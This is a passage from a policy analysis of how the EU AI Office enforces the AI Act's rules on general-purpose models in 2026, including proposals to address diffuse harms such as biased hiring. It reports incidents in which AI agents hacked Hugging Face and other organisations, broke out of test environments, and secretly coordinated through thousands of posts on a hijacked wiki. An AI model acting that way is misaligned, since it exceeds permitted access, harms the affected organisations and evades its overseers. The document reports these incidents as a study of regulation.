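| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary and appropriate; to require it to reduce a risk, an evaluation must first have raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Impose fines | After an intentional or negligent breach |

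The Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or measures. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, such as a chance to respond before a decision.

The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure under Article 93. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

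### Could an evaluation cover several models?

The Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at Union level even if it doesn't suspect the provider of breaking any rule. That could be useful for harms that no single provider causes. But Article 92 leaves some doubt about whether one investigation can cover several models. It allows evaluations of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" but refers to the systemic risks of "models", in the plural.

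The article's use of the singular may not be much of an obstacle in practice. The Office could open ten evaluations to compare how ten models score the same CVs, and nothing in the article seems to forbid this.

Risks from interaction between models are harder to fit under the Act. Suppose the Office ran two companies' trading agents in one simulated market and prices collapsed. Either company could object that the test showed a risk from the pair of agents rather than from its own model. The Office could reply that how a model behaves around other agents is one of its tendencies, and the Code of Practice lists collusion and conflict with other AI among the sources of systemic risk. That reply seems reasonable, but no court has considered it.

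Acting on the results would be harder than getting them. The Office could ask all ten providers to reduce their models' errors, but it would struggle to justify asking one of them to make different errors from the rest. Article 91 also lets the Office request information only from model providers. It could use that article to ask a developer which recruitment firms buy access to its model, but not to ask the supermarket chain how many applicants it had turned down.

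### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

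Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety. Others hadn't, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. She didn't name any companies. The questions covered:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
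- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The Office also sent requests about copyright and training data to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training content or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

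Reports differ on how many companies received the safety questions. Euractiv and Mondaq give the figure of more than 30 companies only for the copyright requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman who gave the same figure for requests about safety, security and training combined. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) applies the figure to requests about safety and security alone.

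The figure of 30 companies very probably refers to the copyright requests, or to all the requests together. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk models, so 30 would be far too many for questions about Article 55. Mätzler says providers of systemic-risk models received "additional questions" on Article 55, which suggests the other recipients got a shorter letter.

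The letters were titled "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it still doesn't reply, according to Euractiv. A careless answer may be riskier than a late one, since the Commission can also fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48. A few days later, Euronews reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin, who relays this report for The Next Web, says the outlet hadn't independently verified it. It is unclear whether these requests were the August letters or later ones.

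The Commission doesn't seem to have announced any model evaluations, measures under Article 93 or fines by December. It may have started work that it hasn't made public.

A cautious start was to be expected. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission had just announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, and Donald Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. But researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

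Information requests are a sensible first step, because the Office can't tell whether a company's safeguards are adequate until it knows what they are. But if the replies confirm serious problems and the Office hasn't acted by the spring, Touzet's worry will look justified.

### Did the EU learn of the attack from a blog post?

The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. He called on the Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe had responded with "silence".

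The Commission disputes this account. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. Anthropic's incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

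Benifei's complaint, taken literally, is probably wrong, because the official was in a better position to know. But the official didn't say how long before publication the companies had been in touch, and a day's notice would hardly answer the criticism.

The larger problem his complaint raises is that the Office depends on companies for its information. The Digital SME Alliance observed that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. In July the Commission couldn't compel OpenAI to hand over documents, although the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year. It can now, but it still has to learn of an incident before it can ask about it.

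### What counts as a serious incident?

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition refers to AI systems, even though Article 55 requires reports from providers of models. It doesn't mention hacking, but the Code covers this by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

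Four sets of incidents from 2026 show how this has worked so far:

| Incident | Who discovered it | Did the company file a formal report? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently | Yes |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic, in a review of its own tests | It informed the Commission; a formal report is unconfirmed |
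| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems, a software registry | Outside researchers | No |

Anthropic deserves some credit for finding its three cases itself. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, it did so by checking more than 140,000 of its test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders discovered at least two of OpenAI's three incidents.

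OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI hadn't reported the incident. Both accounts rely on the Commission, and it isn't clear which is right.

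There is less doubt about the RubyGems case, in which a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the more serious claim.

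Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report fairly narrowly. That seems likely, though the rules leave some room for a narrow reading. The Next Web finds no obvious deadline for reporting cases where agents behave in a way nobody intended but cause no measurable damage, as may be true of the wiki. Such cases can still be important warnings. The agents on the wiki were coordinating without permission, and the agents that later attacked Hugging Face did the same with much worse results.

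Herbosch (2026) similarly argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A duty to report near misses would give the Office earlier warning, but its small staff would also have to read more reports about trivial events.

### Does the Act apply to a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic also have a possible legal defence. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. All the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations began as tests. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers the break-ins. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market.

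The defence looks weak for at least one model. The Digital SME Alliance points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, was already on sale in Europe. Further tests of it were therefore not pre-release tests.

The argument that the Act does not apply before release is stronger for the unreleased model that OpenAI considers mainly responsible. Still, Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the reference to development would mean very little if everything before release fell outside the Act. But if OpenAI never places the model on the market, the Commission would need to explain how the duty arises.

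A decision against either company could bring this question before the Court of Justice. An information request is less likely to, because the company can answer it instead of challenging it.

### Staff, experts and complaints

The Office has few people for this work. Virkkunen said earlier in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that an estimated 35 of about 145 staff supervise the most powerful models.

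The EU is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). If all of them worked on the most advanced models, the number of staff supervising those models would roughly double. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain of at least 160 people for this supervision by 2030, more than twice that total. According to Dagens PS, recruitment is slow because the EU's fixed pay scales can't match private AI salaries.

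The Office's workload could be considerable. In a plausible hypothetical where ten providers each have two models that need an updated report every six months, the Office would receive 40 updates a year. It would also receive reports on new models, incident reports and replies to its requests.

The AI Office gets outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist from Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. No qualified alert from the panel seems to have become public. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered it access to its Mythos model.

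The Commission opened three channels for complaints and tips in August. The European Commission describes who can use them:

- Anyone can use the Complaint Tool, but only to report providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises.
- People who work with providers of systems or models can use the Whistleblower Tool.
- Downstream providers have a channel for complaints about the providers of the models they use.

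An applicant who suspects that a recruitment tool is biased therefore can't use any of the three routes to complain about the model behind it. The software firm could complain about the model's developer, but it may not want a dispute with its main supplier. An employee of the developer could report a bias test that the company had ignored. This may be the most promising route, but it depends on an employee noticing the problem and being willing to report it.

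If an independent firm made the tool, the applicant would have to go to a national authority. Many countries were slow to set up these authorities. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single contact point.

### Has any action concerned a harm to society?

None of the Office's known actions on model providers mainly concerns a diffuse harm. The safety questions were about theft, containment, evaluators and monitoring, and the reported incidents all involved agents gaining access they shouldn't have had. The copyright requests affect many authors and artists, but they cover training data, not the models' effect on those people's incomes. The Commission's investigation of Grok's sexualised images does concern a harm to large numbers of people, but it falls under the Digital Services Act.

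The questions about monitoring come closest. A developer that tracks how people use its model might notice that thousands of employers rely on it, or that many users are becoming dependent on it. It is not publicly known whether the Office asked about anything like this.

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT, a digital rights organisation, had already warned in August that headlines shouldn't drive enforcement and that the Commission must resist putting all its resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, according to Dagens PS. Her warning is fair, but the Office had good reason to start where it did, because AI agents had just broken into several organisations.

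The Commission doesn't seem to regard these other harms as outside its remit. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, when enforcement began, the Commission said providers of the most advanced models must address "threats to fundamental rights" as well as the four risks the Code specifies. The Code leaves each provider to look for those threats itself, so the Commission's statement gives them more prominence than the Code does.

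The Office can do less about models released before August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* also mentions. If many recruitment tools still run on such a model, its provider doesn't yet have to show that it has considered discrimination.

For newer models, the Office could already use Article 91 to ask every provider of a systemic-risk model how it decided whether discrimination was a systemic risk. This would take a small team a few weeks, and the answers would show how many providers had looked for bias before concluding that they didn't need to assess it.

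## How could the regime be changed to reach wider risks?

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the EU already has the tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control, and that the Act could keep pace because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. Some critics think the Act already asks too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to overregulation of high-risk systems and calls the changes in the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real".

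Proposals to widen the regime therefore go against the political mood, but several of them wouldn't need new legislation:

| Change | Legal step | Gap it could narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Designate widely used models | Commission decision under Article 51 and Annex XIII | Popular models below the compute threshold |
| Move the compute threshold | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | Models on the wrong side of the line |
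| Add risks to the Code of Practice | A revised Code | Risks that providers can now decide not to assess fully |
| Redefine systemic risk | Amendment by Parliament and Council | Harms that aren't specific to the most advanced models |
| Assess model and platform together | Guidance at first; an amendment to make it binding | Harms like those from Grok on X |
| Monitor across providers | Voluntary schemes and existing powers; an amendment to compel data from others | Shared mistakes and interaction between systems |
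| Liability, licensing or compute limits | Mostly new legislation | Harms that tests miss |

### What can the Commission do without new legislation?

The Commission could start by designating a model because of its reach. The 70-billion-parameter model from earlier would be an obvious candidate, because it has 12,000 business users but too little training compute for the presumption to apply. The Act's negotiators thought this was possible, and their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) describes systemic risk as based on capabilities "or based on size and impact through reach". The Commission's research arm has also studied reach as a criterion, in one of six reports listed in MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

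Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as an alternative to compute. They argue that it is easier to measure, harder to game and less likely to go out of date, and that risk is proportional to the number of people exposed. They are right about exposure, but users are easy to count only when they reach a model through its provider's servers. The Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, so it could add estimates of how many people use a model through other companies' products.

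More awkwardly, designating models for their reach might impose the wrong duties. A provider that followed the Code would have to assess whether its unremarkable model helped people make nerve agents, but it could decide that biased hiring wasn't a systemic risk because the bias wasn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Designation would therefore bring popular models into the regime without ensuring that anyone assessed the harms that come from their wide use.

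Most of the pressure on the compute threshold is to raise it. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that the French government wanted the threshold updated before the model duties began to apply that August. Industry lobbying in 2025 included a call for 10^26 FLOP, which on its own would narrow the regime.

Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover the 70-billion-parameter model. At the chip speed the Commission assumes, a training run of that size takes about 1.7 million chip-hours. If an hour costs €2, a company that spent €3.4 million on training could fall under the regime, and might then spend a large part of that sum again on evaluations. That extra cost would be hard to justify for a model with 50 customers.

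Raising the threshold and designating more models seems better than doing either alone. Meyers and colleagues expect the compute threshold to matter less anyway as the AI Office gains experience, because there are few enough providers for the Office to examine each one. Merger authorities, by contrast, need simple thresholds because their cases come from the whole economy.

Designating models based on reach would reduce legal certainty. Companies already find the distinctions on systemic risk hard to interpret, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, and training compute is the one part of the classification that they can calculate for themselves. But a provider designated on reach has no extra duties until the Commission informs it, so it can't breach them without knowing that they apply.

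The third option is to revise the Code. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate revisions, and a new version could put discrimination back among the specified systemic risks. Every signatory would then have to evaluate models for it, set acceptance criteria and look for external evaluators. But the Code can't extend the Act, so if the narrow reading of "specific" is correct, a provider could refuse to follow the new part or withdraw from the Code altogether.

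A more modest revision would keep the four risks but require evidence from any provider that leaves out a risk on the longer list. A provider that left out discrimination, for example, would have to show test results for its new model and an older one. This would fit even the narrow reading, under which only the comparison between models matters.

Guidance on high-risk systems could also help. According to Mondaq, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat several AI systems, including agents that coordinate linked actions, as one system if their combined purpose is high-risk. A firm therefore couldn't escape the rules by splitting its recruitment tool into a CV reader, a scorer and an email agent. But the guidelines wouldn't combine the agents of two rival firms that happen to react to each other.

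Meyers and colleagues also mention adding to the list of high-risk uses as new risks from agents appear. The Commission can do this by delegated act, but only within the areas the Act already covers, such as employment. It could add a new kind of staff monitoring to the list, but adding companion chatbots would probably require amending the Act.

### Separating the risk from the models

Hacker and colleagues want lawmakers to define systemic risk separately from deciding which models' providers must assess it. The present definition mixes the two by requiring the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They would drop this requirement and define systemic risk by its effects and its ability to spread.

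The Act could still limit the duties to certain models. Hacker and colleagues suggest limits based on training compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. These limits would be openly practical, meant to protect small firms, give companies a clear rule or concentrate enforcement where it matters most.

If people use a small company's image model to make fake nudes, the harm could be systemic under the proposal even though the model was never advanced. But the company might be too small to have any duties under Article 55, so the proposal would change little for that model except its label. The proposal matters much more for providers already in the regime. They would have to assess biased hiring and false answers by their scale and severity, and could no longer dismiss them because older models were just as bad or worse.

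Hacker and colleagues would also remove the condition that a risk have a significant impact on the Union market. Until then, they want guidelines or a recital to explain that such an impact includes effects on fundamental rights. Guidelines would be quicker, though a court could disagree with them.

One possible objection is based on Article 114, the Act's internal-market legal basis. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive against tobacco advertising because the legislature has no general power to regulate the market under this article. A law has to genuinely improve the conditions for trade or competition. But this test applies to the law as a whole, so individual definitions don't have to mention the market. The Digital Services Act, for instance, has no market condition. Common duties for model providers also prevent 27 different sets of national duties, whether or not the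 harm is economic.

The breadth of the new definition is a more serious problem. Almost any widely used product has some negative effect on society, so providers would need to know which effects count. Hacker and colleagues offer four criteria: the scale of the harm, whether it is collective (more than the sum of individual harms), whether it might be irreversible, and whether complex connections let it spread. Bias against "substantial portions" of a protected group would meet these criteria, but a single biased rejection would not. The criteria leave open how large a portion has to be.

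Experts may not settle such questions either. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on a "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can produce legitimate but incompatible models of the same systemic risk, and regulators have no principled way to choose between them.

The high-risk rules face a similar difficulty. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann points out that the Act sets no numerical limit for bias or loss of privacy, and that setting one would involve political and ethical judgement. He interprets the rules using a principle from safety regulation, under which a company must reduce a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

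The same principle could make a duty on diffuse harm more workable. Suppose that €200,000 of extra training would halve the gap between a model's scores for older and younger applicants, and that thousands of employers use the model. The provider should pay for the training, and it doesn't need to know whether the bias has denied 3,000 people an interview or 30,000. The principle helps much less with job losses, because a provider has no comparable fix short of making its model worse at the work.

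### Assessing the model and the platform together

For models inside platforms, Hacker and colleagues propose a "reciprocal risk analysis" with three parts:

- how the AI changes the risks that the platform already assesses under the Digital Services Act;
- how the platform changes the risks of the model, for instance by showing its output to millions of people;
- which risks exist only because the two are together.

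Their example is Microsoft's search engine Bing, where testing the chatbot's accuracy isn't enough because the company also has to consider how AI answers change what people find and how far a mistake spreads. The remedies may differ too. Better training data can reduce a model's bias, but a platform might also have to stop its recommendation algorithm from concentrating biased posts on vulnerable people, even if users then spend less time on the site.

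The Omnibus has made it easier to introduce a joint assessment under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, because the Commission now enforces both laws against the largest services. According to National Law Review, the AI Office can carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission could ask for a joint assessment in guidance and apply Recital 118's presumption of compliance only to companies that had done one. A binding duty would need changes to both laws, including the rule that stops officials from reusing information gathered under one law for the other without the company's consent.

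Companies will object to a further assessment, but a joint one could replace two overlapping documents. It is harder to arrange when the model and the platform belong to different companies, because the platform's operator would need test results that the model's provider considers confidential. Grok would not have faced this problem, because X and xAI had the same owner. A joint assessment also would not cover services with fewer than 45 million users.

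### Who could watch all the providers at once?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks don't give regulators the means to oversee AI agents or intervene in what they do. Several proposals would add monitoring that isn't tied to one company.

The most developed proposal is a shared database of incidents. Meyers and colleagues take their examples from cybersecurity, where a common register gives every known vulnerability its own identifier, and from US aviation, where the regulator runs a central hub for safety information. AI companies would report incidents in a standard format. Authorities and other companies would see the details, and the public would see a less detailed version. As in cybersecurity, a company would have time to fix a weakness before others learnt of it.

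This would help close a gap in the rules for models below the systemic-risk level. Their providers have no duty to report serious incidents, and the providers and the firms that build on their models don't have to tell each other about them. With this change, if one firm's AI travel agent followed hidden instructions in a website, another firm using the same model could find out before the same thing happened to its own customers.

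Meyers and colleagues want industry to build the database, which would avoid the need for legislation. But a voluntary scheme is likely to miss the companies with the most embarrassing incidents. Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets and breaking competition law, since rivals that exchange information may look like a cartel. Meyers and colleagues therefore ask for guidelines on what companies can safely share.

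Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar request for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin says much of this was already law in Europe. The Code does include the evaluators, but the Act contains no waiver from competition rules. A narrow waiver seems reasonable, since two companies should be able to discuss how their agents escaped from a test and don't need to discuss prices or customers to do so.

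A database of incidents would still say little about biased hiring, in which there may be no incident to record. For that, the useful information is how many employers depend on the same model. Competition authorities have a simple measure of concentration: they square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. If five models handle 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of automated hiring decisions, the index is:

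60² + 20² + 10² + 5² + 5² = 4,150

If five models each had a fifth of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, would be 2,000. A regulator could publish this index each year for hiring, lending and other sensitive uses. It would also have to test how far the models' mistakes overlap.

Some of the data exists. Meyers and colleagues note that many businesses get their models through cloud platforms, such as Microsoft's, which offers more than 1,700. These platforms presumably know which customers run which model, although they may not know what for. The AI Office can demand information from model providers and about the AI systems it supervises, but neither power seems to cover a cloud platform that only distributes other companies' models. Requiring these platforms to report would therefore probably need an amendment to the Act. In its 2025 paper, France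 instead asked for the Digital Markets Act to cover the whole AI value chain. That could reduce the power of a dominant supplier, but more competition wouldn't necessarily make the models' mistakes less alike.

Someone would also have to interpret the figures. One option is a body like the European Systemic Risk Board, which can issue warnings and recommendations about the financial system but can't give banks orders. The AI Office could start now by comparing how the main models score the same CVs, but a new body with its own right to data would need legislation.

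It would be hard to decide how to act on a warning that ten models all reject the same applicants, because no single company would be at fault. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments can easily pay for the expertise needed to oversee agents. The CV comparison would be cheap, though, and would show whether anything more ambitious was worthwhile.

### Liability after the harm

All these proposals depend on someone identifying the risk. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, which gives the company a reason to prevent that harm whether or not a test for the risk exists.

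The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the AI did, so the victim wouldn't have had to explain how the model worked internally. The Commission gave the example of someone who suffers discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected strongly.

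The new Product Liability Directive did become law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage or refused to disclose evidence. The developer of a defective model inside a product can be liable along with the product's maker.

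But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so somebody who developed a diagnosed illness because of a companion chatbot might have a claim. The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it doesn't help the rejected applicants, and the proposal that mentioned their case has been withdrawn. They can still use ordinary discrimination law, but with all the problems of proof that the withdrawn directive was supposed to reduce.

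Reviving the proposal would help an applicant who already suspects a biased tool. It would do less for harm spread thinly across many people, because people rarely sue over a small loss they can't see. If 5,000 people each lose a chance worth €500, they lose €2.5 million in total, but no single claim is worth a lawyer's time. EU law lets certain organisations sue on behalf of consumers, including over breaches of the AI Act, but a job applicant probably isn't a consumer.

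Liability may also fail to cover harms that nobody could have foreseen. Under the new directive, unless a member state decides otherwise, a maker can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This protects companies from impossible demands, but it leaves victims to bear the loss from defects that testing could not have caught.

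### Licences and compute limits

Under a licensing system, a provider would need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, much as makers of medicines and aircraft need approval from their regulators. This would require amending the Act, and providers would no longer decide for themselves whether their models' risks are acceptable.

Licensing wouldn't improve the tests, but when they were inconclusive, the regulator could refuse approval, or approve a companion chatbot for 100,000 users and wait for a year of data on their wellbeing before allowing more. This is probably the only proposal here that deals directly with harms that take months to appear. The delay would be a major drawback, since most models are out of date within a year. Large companies could bear it more easily than small ones, and some might not release their models in Europe. With a few dozen people to evaluate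 models, the Office couldn't license more than a handful without causing further delays.

Limits on compute go further, by preventing anyone from training or selling a model above a certain size. They don't depend on tests, which can be an advantage for weapons or loss of control, because a dangerous capability might not appear in an evaluation. The EU would have trouble enforcing a training limit on data centres in other countries, so in practice it could only keep the resulting models off its own market. A sales ban would also fit Article 114 better than a limit on research.

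A compute limit would do almost nothing to reduce diffuse harm. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not affect the 405-billion-parameter model, the 70-billion-parameter one or any recruitment tool built on them.
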